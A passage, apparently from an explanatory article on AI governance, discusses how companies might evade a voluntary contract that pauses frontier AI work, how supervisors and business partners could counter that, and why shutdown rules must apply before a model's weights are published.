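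Evasion is harder to prevent. A company facing a stop on years of work could leave a voluntary contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. It could also describe a training run as routine maintenance, or define the triggers so narrowly that they never apply. Supervisors can reduce this kind of cheating by writing the definitions themselves and examining the original computer records. Cloud providers, insurers and customers could refuse to deal with companies that left the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this arrangement would bind only willing companies, and that binding the others would require a law with licences and penalties.

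A frontier developer can't easily move abroad, because it needs huge data centres. According to The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%, so rules that covered both countries would leave few places to go. Those rules would have to apply before a developer published a model's weights, because afterwards no single company could carry out an order to shut the model down.
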